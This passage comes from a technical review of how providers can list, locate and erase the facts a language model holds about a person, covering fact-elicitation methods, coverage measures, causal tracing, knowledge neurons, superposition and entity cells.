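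The entity is the answer to each of these questions, as in "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", so they cover the direction from fact to entity, which a list of attributes leaves out. The search averaged 88 rounds for each public figure and 14 for each invented author, with up to ten queries a round. CONFS took about four minutes per author on a single processor.

### Deciding which answers to keep

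A model that has run out of facts about someone may invent more, so each method filters its results. Ma and colleagues had the model judge each answer five times, shuffling the order of "Yes" and "No", and kept only the answers it approved every time. Kim and colleagues sampled five new answers to each question and used a separate model to check whether these contradicted the original answer. MAGE filters items by how often they come up.

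All of these filters test consistency, so they can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Yamashita and colleagues also had each model check its own triples, but GPT-4 judged that only 69% of the surviving triples from Mistral-7B and 55% from Llama 3.1-8B were correct.

A false item may still belong on the list. Kim and colleagues argue that a stable but incorrect answer should stay in scope because the model will keep giving it to users. The Norwegian man who complained that ChatGPT had invented a murder conviction for him would want that conviction on the list. The investigator should mark each item as true, false or unknown, because a false item may need to be corrected and a true one erased.

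Filters can also remove real facts. An item that appears in only one of MAGE's ten responses fails the threshold, even though it may be an obscure detail the model has learned. It would be safer to save such items and check each one with a ranking test like Staufer's.

### How much of the target set the lists capture

Ma and colleagues introduced knowledge coverage to measure this. Their version matches each item on the constructed list to the most similar pair in the target set, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Each target pair receives the highest score among the items matched to it, or zero if it has none, and coverage is the average over all target pairs. If eight of an author's 20 pairs had highest scores averaging 0.75 and the other 12 had no matches, coverage would be 0.30. This is more generous than counting captured facts, because a near match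 earns partial credit.

The published results use different measures and different people, so only large differences between them mean much.

| How the model produced the list | What the researchers compared it with | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| 20 self-written questions | 20 taught pairs per TOFU author | 31% (text similarity) |
| 40 self-written questions | The same | 41% (text similarity) |
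| Confession, follow-up questions and filter | 400 taught pairs for 20 TOFU authors | 38% (strict match) |
| Triples on open request | Facts about real people that the model could answer | 38% (Mistral-7B), 43% (Llama 3.1-8B) |
| Triples, one relation at a time | The same | 88% (Mistral-7B), 87% (Llama 3.1-8B) |

Longer lists brought diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues collected ten usable items in one round of questioning but needed about 36 rounds to collect 40. The longer list roughly doubled coverage, from 21% to 41%.

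The 38% for CONFS is probably an underestimate, because Kim and colleagues required a single item to match a whole TOFU answer, while their method deliberately splits answers into small facts. For example, one TOFU answer gives an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka, Bangladesh. The CONFS list had separate items linking him to Dhaka and to Bangladesh, but neither counted. In more than half of the misses, at least part of the answer was on the list. However, some of these partial matches had the wrong relation. The Dhaka item was a question about where the author "is located", not where he was born.

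Supplying the relations made by far the largest difference, but Yamashita and colleagues took their list of relations from ParaRel, a set of sentence templates for common facts, and used the same templates to write the test questions. The 88% therefore shows that a model will supply most of the facts when it is given the right relations, but it is little evidence about facts that fit no relation on the list. For a person, WikiMem would provide a longer list of relations.

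The methods also miss different facts. On TOFU profiles, Li and colleagues found that MAGE recovered a birth year, awards and book titles that self-questioning missed. MAGE missed the occupations of an author's parents, which self-questioning recovered, possibly because MAGE looks for distinct named items. Neither method recovered gender.

When Yamashita and colleagues repeatedly asked the model for triples about Jesus Christ while erasing them, it gave central facts first, such as Bethlehem and the Sermon on the Mount, and marginal ones later. A search that stops early will therefore tend to miss marginal facts, which for a private individual could include the old address or medical detail that prompted the request.

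### What missing facts cost

Ma and colleagues compared erasure using the true target set with erasure using a constructed list of the same length. They measured forget quality, the *p*-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with one that never learned about the author. A high value means the test finds little difference between the two models. Llama 2-7B scored 0.03 before erasure. Negative preference optimisation with rehearsal of unrelated facts, one of the strongest unlearning methods, raised this to 0.5253 with the true target set but only to 0.0875 with the constructed list. The gap was almost the same for a smaller model, Phi-1.5.

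A high *p*-value is weak evidence of removal, because a test on only 20 questions per author can easily miss a difference. But the researchers also replaced the constructed list with pairs from the target set, a quarter at a time, keeping its length at 20 pairs. As coverage rose from 0.31 to 1, forget quality improved for most of the five unlearning methods, and the model's other abilities stayed about the same. Making the constructed list longer also improved forget quality, but it caused four of the five methods to do more damage to other knowledge.

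The size of the gap also depends on the method. The scores were 0.2981 and 0.2765 for a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know". The original answers remained fairly probable, so the method seems mainly to have taught the model to refuse.

Kim and colleagues tested whether erasing some facts about an author weakens the rest. For each of 20 TOFU authors, they divided 15 facts into three groups of five. They taught the model the first two groups but included only the first in the erasure request. They never taught it the third group, and included that group in only one version of the request. They then applied gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which adjusts the weights to make the answers in the request less probable. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before erasure and after 60 steps.

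| Facts | Before | Request lists learned facts only | Request also lists never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the erasure request listed five facts about an author, all of which the model had learned, the five omitted facts about that author weakened only about as much as facts about other authors.

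### Why erasure does not spread to the missing facts

Kim and colleagues explain the result with gradients. Let *L*(*D*) be the model's average loss on a set of questions *D*, which is the NLL of the correct answers. The gradient *g*(*D*) is a list with one number per weight, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Gradient ascent on a forget set *F* moves the weights *θ* a small step *η* in the direction of its gradient:

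*θ*′ = *θ* + *η* *g*(*F*)

For a small step, the loss on any other set *D* changes by approximately

Δ*L*(*D*) ≈ *η* ⟨*g*(*F*), *g*(*D*)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In a model with only two weights, the gradients (3, 0) and (2, 1) have an inner product of 6, so erasing the first set also damages the second. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2) have an inner product of 0, so erasing the first set does not affect the second.

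To test whether erasure spreads to other facts about the same entity, the researchers took the inner product of the requested facts with the omitted facts about the same author, and subtracted the inner product of the requested facts with facts about other authors. The difference stayed near zero throughout the erasure, so the weight changes that erased the requested facts affected the author's other facts no more than facts about other authors.

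The experimental design may partly explain this. The model had learned the omitted facts almost perfectly, so their loss started close to zero, where gradients tend to be small. The measured probabilities in the table are stronger evidence.

### What never-learned facts cost

Adding facts that the model had never learned made the erasure of the learned ones barely more effective, but it lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The same mathematics separates the two contributions. Since half of the longer request consisted of never-learned facts, the change in loss on the other authors is

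Δ*L*(others) ≈ *η* [½ ⟨*g*(learned), *g*(others)⟩ + ½ ⟨*g*(never learned), *g*(others)⟩]

The second inner product was much larger than the first. Kim and colleagues reason that if the model never learned a fact, it has no specific memory of that fact for the update to change, so the update changes weights that many other answers share.

Realistic lists have the same problem. On a list of question-and-answer pairs produced by free recall, 91% of the items lay outside what the model had been taught, and erasing them raised the loss on other authors by 3.53, from 0.45. On the CONFS list, 54% of the items lay outside what the model had been taught, and the loss rose by 0.11. A person who sends the provider a long list of facts to remove could therefore harm the model without gaining any privacy, unless the provider first checks which items the model holds.

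Li and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with this. They varied the share of correct items from MAGE's lists from 0% to 100%, and the results of gradient ascent hardly changed. A likely explanation is that the model itself generated MAGE's incorrect items and already gave them some probability, whereas the never-learned facts came from outside. If so, the filter should check whether the model produces an item consistently, and whether the item is true matters much less for successful erasure.

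### From invented authors to real people

The experiments behind the 0.0875 and the table of probabilities both used TOFU authors, which the model learned through fine-tuning, and facts learned this way may be unusually fragile. Ma and colleagues compared them with facts about celebrities that a model had learned in its original training. Three of the five unlearning methods damaged knowledge of other fine-tuned authors more than general knowledge, but when the methods were applied to celebrities, knowledge of other celebrities was damaged no more than general knowledge. The damage to other authors that Kim and colleagues found may therefore overstate what would happen to ordinary knowledge. When they tested real authors, adding never-learned facts sharply reduced the probability of correct answers, but the model's text overlapped with those answers almost as much as before.

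Evidence from real people is more limited. Kim and colleagues replaced a benchmark's standard forget set with a CONFS list for ten public figures. The two gave almost identical results under gradient ascent. When they trained the model to refuse, the CONFS list worked better, reducing the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to 0.37, compared with 0.53 for the standard set.

Yamashita and colleagues erased 30 real people from each of two models. Erasure removed every fact they tested, whether the fact list had about 40% coverage or almost 90%. Their method also trained the model against its own general descriptions of the person, and they continued until the tested answers were gone. However, Llama 3.1-8B answered only 70% of questions about other people's attributes after erasure with the shorter list, compared with 86% with the fuller one. Poor coverage can therefore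 damage neighbour facts even when the erasure looks complete.

A real person's target set is unknown, so the investigator should run several methods separately and record which method found each item, in which direction, and under how many phrasings. Statistical estimates of how many facts remain unlisted depend on how often separate searches find the same item.

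## Trace individual facts to layers, neurons and weights

Once a provider has a list of the facts a model associates with an entity, it can look for the layers, neurons, directions or weights that the model depends on to recall each one. This step is called localisation. It might help the provider change as little of the model as possible, or check whether an erased fact is still there. Localisation requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can attempt it only on open models.

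The main methods come from three studies, published between 2021 and 2023, of models that are old and small by today's standards. Later researchers have confirmed some of the studies' conclusions and revised others.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. The method damages the model's information about an entity, then repairs one piece of it to see whether the right answer returns. It takes three runs:

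1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the software saves the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for the entity's name before they enter the first layer. The model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the software repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

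Let *P* be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, *P*\* its probability in the corrupted run, and *P*\*(*h*) its probability after the software restores vector *h*. Then

total effect = *P* − *P*\*

indirect effect of *h* = *P*\*(*h*) − *P*\*

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. Suppose, using invented values, that restoring the vector at the end of "Needle" in one layer raises the probability to 0.401, while restoring the vector at "city" in the same layer raises it only to 0.003. The indirect effects are 0.400 and 0.002, so the vector at "Needle" carries far more of the information needed to predict "Seattle". In practice, researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the location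 less precise.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the last token of a name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

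### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual neurons. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word. Their attribution score measures how much a neuron contributes to the right answer. If *ā* is the neuron's normal activation on a prompt, the score is

Attr = *ā* ∫₀¹ [∂*P*(*αā*)/∂*a*] d*α*

Here *P*(*αā*) is the probability of the right answer when the software sets the neuron to a fraction *α* of its normal activation. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activation. If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the score is 0.15.

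A neuron can score highly because it responds to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To filter these out, the researchers scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the filter until the average for each relation fell between two and five.

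Switching these neurons off reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. A neuron that helps the model recall one person's birthplace may therefore also help it recall other people's.

### Enrichment and extraction

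Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact gets from the name to the answer. They ran GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". By blocking attention between chosen tokens, they identified three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the entity to the vector at the last token of its name. This is enrichment.
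2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers extracts the requested attribute ("Apple") from the enriched vector.

To test for enrichment, the researchers converted the vector at the end of the name into a list of its 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for an entity also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early MLPs at that position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The conversion into tokens is approximate, especially in early layers.

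To study extraction, researchers checked which token each layer's attention output most favoured at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, that token matched the model's answer in at least one layer. For MLP outputs, the figure was 31.3%.

Enrichment is useful when searching for everything a model has learned about an entity. The model processes text from left to right, so when a question comes after the entity's name, the vector at the name cannot depend on the question. The vector therefore has to carry any information about the entity that might be needed later.

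### What newer models show

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs again had the largest effects in the GPT models and most of the Llama models. In the Qwen models, early attention also had large effects.

Two follow-up tests on Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave conflicting results about the role of attention. The researchers first repeated the tracing while holding the output of one attention layer at its corrupted value. This reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, compared with 84% when they did the same to an MLP layer. But when they switched off attention in five neighbouring early layers, the model produced far fewer words related to the entity. The researchers trust the second test more because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer. A provider therefore cannot assume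 that a location found in one model family, or with one test, will hold for another.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name need no further processing. This layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the idea of early enrichment.

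They then searched for a small set of layers that was enough on its own to retrieve a fact. For example, they asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue but gave every layer outside the set vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those outside layers to process Merkel's name. Nearly all facts needed several layers, and 79% of the sets in Qwen and 33% in Llama skipped at least one layer. The results contradict the view that a single layer retrieves a fact.

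For about 80% of the facts, the researchers also found a second path through later layers. Erasing a fact from the first path might therefore leave it recoverable through the second. It is unclear whether models normally use these second paths or only do so when someone intervenes as the researchers did.

Evidence since 2024 has weakened the case for knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar in BERT. It identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", as clearly as it had identified neurons for facts. Changing such neurons shifted probabilities but had little effect on which word the model predicted.

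*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a replication on 20 prompts in one layer of a model. Although the answers varied, including "Paris" and "Jupiter", the same eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct information rather than store facts.

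Switching off one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability, according to the formula for the attribution score, so the rise must come from switching off 20 neurons together or from a difference in how the scores were calculated. Twenty prompts are also too few to settle the question.

### Whether a trace shows where to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They traced each fact, then replaced the answer with a false one using ROME, which edits one MLP layer, and repeated the edit at several layers.

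Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and the related method MEMIT usually edit. Edits at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers trace strength and editing success were almost unrelated.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked so well at every layer except the last that tracing had little variation left to explain. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where it explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

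A successful edit also does not show that the edited part stored the fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Heads chosen by a localisation method worked much better than random ones with a simple edit, but random heads often worked just as well with the best edit the researchers could find. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact, but the result is a good reason to compare any set of components found by localisation with a random set of the same size.

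Hase and colleagues argue that tracing does show where information appears during the computation, but not where a change would have the most effect. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that if recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by disrupting any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit. It reports that this protects similar but unrelated facts better than editing methods based on causal tracing, but makes the model's text somewhat less fluent. If Wang and Veitch are right, though, better edits do not prove that the chosen neurons store the fact.

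A provider can still use tracing to choose which token to edit. ROME works better on average at the last token of the name, where Meng and colleagues found the strongest early effects. A better way to choose the layer is to edit a sample of facts at several layers and compare the results.

### Editing the entity or the relation

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* that changing a triple from the entity's side and changing it from the relation's side give different results, although the results should be the same. They edited triples from each side and tested every edit from both. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the new answer.

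| Method and side edited | Tested from the entity side | Tested from the relation side |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, entity | 99.99% | 91.37% |
| ROME, relation | 30.95% | 100% |
| MEMIT, entity | 99.87% | 92.36% |
| MEMIT, relation | 18.92% | 100% |

Edits from the entity side mostly carried over to the relation side, but edits from the relation side mostly did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. The edits alone are weak evidence for this, since an edit can work somewhere other than where the fact is stored. They better support the practical lesson that a provider that edits from one side should test from both.

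The researchers also ran causal tracing with noise added to the words for the relation instead of the name. Restoring attention in the middle and upper layers then had a strong effect, as did restoring the higher MLPs. Because attention moves information between tokens, restoring it may only let information about the relation reach the answer again, so this result does not prove that attention stores relational knowledge.

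Geva and colleagues found more direct evidence in the weights of the attention heads. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head linked a token of the name to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds of them. Erasing an entity by changing only MLPs could leave such links in place.

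### Whether the location survives rewording

Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, set out three criteria for a reliable localisation method:

- **Consistency:** different wordings of a fact should lead to the same parameters.
- **Relevance:** related facts should lead to more similar sets of parameters than unrelated facts do.
- **Unbiasedness:** a string of random words should give more even scores across the parameters than a sentence that states a fact.

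Their benchmark tests consistency with 13,675 facts, each in three wordings. It measures how much the located sets overlap across the wordings of one fact (*S*₁) and how much they overlap with the sets for all the facts (*S*₂). The score is

RSim = max[(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (1 − *S*₂), 0]

For example, if the three wordings overlap by 40% and the overlap with all the facts is 25%, the score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Without this correction, neurons that rank highly on every prompt, like the eight in *Darkness Visible*, would make a method look consistent.

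The paper defines these tests but does not report how any localisation method scores on them. The published wordings need checking before use because those for "named after" repeat the ones for "capital of".

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently different wordings of a fact led to the same neurons. They divided the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one. If three wordings lead to the sets {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only C recurs among the eight neurons, so the score is 0.125.

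In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were classed as inconsistent under all three localisation methods the researchers tried, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose, but the overlap was low even for the facts they called consistent. In Llama 3 8B, the average overlap score was between 0.16 and 0.19 for consistent facts and 0.03 for the others.

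Low overlap might mean only that the methods locate neurons badly. To test this, the researchers tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so an increase means the edit damaged the model more generally.

| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording erased | Other wordings erased | Unrelated answers preserved | Increase in perplexity |
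|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent, one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent, all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent, all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording had little effect on the other wordings. Erasing every neuron found with at least one wording worked better across wordings but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the located neurons are tied more to the question than to the fact, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses. When they favoured neurons that recurred across wordings, erasure improved by 8% and 9% over two simpler approaches.

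### Superposition and shared neurons

Even a perfect localisation method might not be able to separate one entity from the rest of the model. Models represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Knowledge in Superposition*, by Hu, Cao and colleagues, illustrates this with a network of three neurons. The network can represent three features in directions at right angles to each other, so changing one does not affect the other two. Six features cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, but the network can still represent them in directions that overlap slightly. Changing one feature then affects others.

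The same happens when an edit changes a fact. In an MLP, the pattern of activations that an entity's name produces acts as a key, and the layer's output for that key carries the fact. If an edit changes the output for key *i* by *δᵢ*, methods such as ROME also change the output for key *j* by

Δ*ⱼ* = *p*(*i*, *j*) *δᵢ*

where *p*(*i*, *j*) measures how much the two keys overlap. With an overlap of 0.05, 5% of the change leaks into the other fact. After edits to 40 facts about one entity, 40 such leaks can reach the same neighbour fact. They may partly cancel out, but if they all push in the same direction, their sum is twice the size of a single edit.

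Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between 128 facts in 11 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most pairs of facts overlapped very little, but a few overlapped much more, so a provider cannot judge the risk from the average alone. Larger models had less overlap.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks meant to untangle superposition by re-describing a model's activations in terms of a larger number of features, each intended to have a clearer meaning. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that features are a better unit than neurons for analysing facts. But even if every feature had one clear meaning, different facts would still share some features. If Mia Müller was born in Kiel, the model may use the same feature for Kiel when it recalls other people's birthplaces or answers questions about the city. The provider needs to break the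 link between Müller and Kiel without changing what the model knows about Kiel.

### Adding up the traces for one entity

Suppose an investigator traces 40 facts about one person and finds about four neurons for each. The combined set of up to 160 neurons may be an inaccurate map of where the model stores facts about that person. It may include neurons that help recall anyone's birthplace, or that respond to almost any prompt, and it may miss neurons that the model uses for other wordings or on a second path. Tracing the same questions about other people would help identify the general-purpose neurons. Repeating the traces with new wordings and aliases would show whether the set keeps growing.

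Tracing cannot add facts to the list, because each trace starts with a question and answer about a fact already on it. The number of neurons found does not indicate how many facts the list is missing.

The research also covers easier facts than a real request would. Hochman and colleagues, for example, used only facts that the model recalled correctly and whose answer was a single token. A street address, a detail the model has only partly learned, or a false story several sentences long would be much harder to trace.

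Traces can still help check an erasure. After changing the model, a provider could search again for a set of layers that produces the old answer. Finding one would show that the erasure was incomplete, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it was complete, because Hochman and colleagues' search method does not try every combination of layers.

Comparing traces may reveal more about the entity than adding them up. A neuron that matters for a person's birthplace, employer and spouse, but not for the same facts about other people, may be part of how the model represents that person. Dai and colleagues found almost no neurons shared between facts with different relations, but they looked at the position of the missing answer. The end of the name is a more promising place to look, because enrichment happens there.

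*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search of this kind for entity cells, single neurons that respond consistently to one entity and affect recall of facts about it. The search uses different facts about the same entity, unlike that of Dai and colleagues, who varied only the wording of a single fact.

Such a search may not succeed for every entity. Hochman and colleagues tried to recover the entity's full name from the vectors along each path, but succeeded for only 13% of the main paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen. Either their decoding method missed many representations of the entity, or a model can often recall a fact without first forming a representation that identifies the entity by name.

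## Look for units that stand for the whole entity

Tracing cannot add facts to the list, so it would help to find a single unit through which the model reaches most of what it has learned about a person. Changing that unit might cut off facts that nobody had listed. Researchers have looked for such units in ordinary models, and a few have built models with a separate memory for entities or facts.

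### Finding a candidate cell

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* searched for entity cells among the neurons of seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The attribute comes before the name, so a neuron that depends on one attribute should respond differently from prompt to prompt.

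They first put all neurons on a common scale. If *a* is a neuron's activation, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation over 399 unrelated prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then

*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*

The stability score rewards neurons that respond both strongly and evenly to prompts about the entity:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

The published formulas also add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

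For example, a neuron with *z* values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 10 scores only 9. But a neuron with values of 1.00 and 1.01 scores 202, although it barely responds to the name. The researchers used only two prompts per entity, and their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about half a million neurons, so some will give nearly equal values by chance. They acknowledge that two prompts can make individual results unstable, so a high score needs support from other tests.

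The search covered 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. These were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entities, mostly films and television series. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28, which fits the evidence for early enrichment.

### Suppressing and activating the cell

To test whether a cell affects recall, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the normal level and 0 is the level for unfamiliar names. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 reduced recall of facts about him to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

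In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 cells passed this test, meaning that suppressing the cell substantially reduced recall for the matching entity without disrupting the model's text in general. The pass rate was 68% for places but 54% for people, who make most data protection requests.

A negative multiplier reverses the direction in which a neuron pushes the residual stream, which is a bigger change than switching the neuron off. The test therefore shows that recall is sensitive to the neuron, but the model might still recall the facts if the neuron were only switched off.

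The second test activated the cell when the name was absent:

1. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. They set the vector at "X" to an average of the vectors for many entities.
3. They moved the activation of Obama's cell towards its usual value for Obama, or well past it.
4. They checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

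The model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities when the name was present. On those 109, activating the entity's own cell recovered the answer 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell recovered it 1.8% of the time, the same as using the average vector alone. The 109 questions covered 79 entities. A single neuron was enough for 41 of these entities, and the top five neurons were enough for 42.

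These results are good evidence that one neuron can direct recall towards one entity, but weaker evidence that most facts about the entity depend on that neuron, because the researchers asked at most two questions about each entity. A real person's forget set could contain dozens of facts, and a provider would need to test many of them.

The scoring was also generous. The model only had to get the first token right, so "Michelle" would count even if the wrong surname followed. The researchers tried nine activation strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best. They note that a fixed strength might give a lower success rate.

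### Misspellings, acronyms and other scripts

The researchers repeated the search with altered names for a few entities. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. If this holds more widely, checking whether an unfamiliar name leads to the same neuron as a known entity could help show whether the name is an alias.

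However, these are case studies of very famous entities. In the four models outside the Qwen family, altered names led to the same top cell in only 30% to 50% of attempts. An investigator should run the search separately for each alias in the reference record, because a change of cell could mean a missed match.

### Entities that share a cell

The study's list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B also contains likely false matches. Three pairs of entities have the same top cell:

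| Entities | Layer and neuron | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | 2, 10473 | Both |
| Japan; Empire of Japan | 1, 7726 | Both |
| Troy; Helen of Troy | 2, 17460 | Troy only |

The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid both passed the suppression test at the same neuron, so a provider that suppressed it to remove the club would also damage recall of facts about the city. Japan and the Empire of Japan are harder to classify as one entity or two, because a reference record might treat them as one country at different dates.

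In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one. The search uses activations at the last token of the name, so the cell may respond to the word "Madrid" or "Troy" rather than to the whole entity. But names that share a word don't always share a cell. Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, as do Muhammad and Muhammad Ali.

The search prompts also do little to distinguish namesakes. "The origin of Georgia" could refer to the country or the US state, and the list includes single names such as Paul, Peter and David. For a private person with a common name, the search might find a cell for a better-known namesake, or for the surname alone. Repeating the search for several namesakes, with context that identifies each one, would help reveal such errors.

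### Results in other models

The evidence is weaker outside Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression test in five models, and how many of those also passed an activation test that compared answer probabilities.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
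| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also reduced recall about the comparison entity, so the effect was less specific. The cells may play a different role in that model, or the search may work poorly on models that represent an entity across many neurons.

Further training of the same model made much less difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, had the same top cell as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B also had most of its top cells in early layers, but its results on the causal tests were weaker and less consistent.

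All 200 entities in the study are well known, so it provides no evidence that a model has a neuron devoted to a private individual. If a person's name appears in only a few training documents, the model may have no such neuron for them.

### Access and storage

A cell can give access to facts without storing them. It shifts the residual stream along the same direction whether the question is about a birthplace or a spouse, so other parts of the model have to use that shift to produce the particular answer. The researchers therefore describe the cells as access points to knowledge that may be spread more widely.

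Disabling a cell could therefore suppress many of the facts without removing them. The model might still retrieve those facts by another route when a question describes the person without naming them.

Intervening at a cell's location can still be useful. In one case study, the researchers optimised a vector to add to the model's activations at Obama's name so that the model would give a different person as his spouse. They penalised changes to six other facts about him, including his birthplace and political party. The intervention altered activations during a run and left the weights unchanged.

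### Clusters of names

A model might represent an entity with a pattern across many neurons rather than a single neuron. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the vectors for different mentions of an entity form a cluster separate from those for other entities. It uses five models, including Llama 3-8B, and text in which each mention is labeled with its entity.

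They measured the clusters with purity and inverse purity, which correspond to precision and recall. Suppose an entity has 10 mentions, and its cluster contains 9 of them and 3 mentions of other entities. Purity is 9/12 because of the three false matches, and inverse purity is 9/10 because of the one missed match.

The researchers combined the two measures into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Reducing Llama 2-7B's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 20 lowered the score by 3%, to 0.90, so the information that separates entities takes up a small part of the vector. This information was clearest in early layers. In the first layer's input, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the state were mixed, but by layer 8 they formed separate groups.

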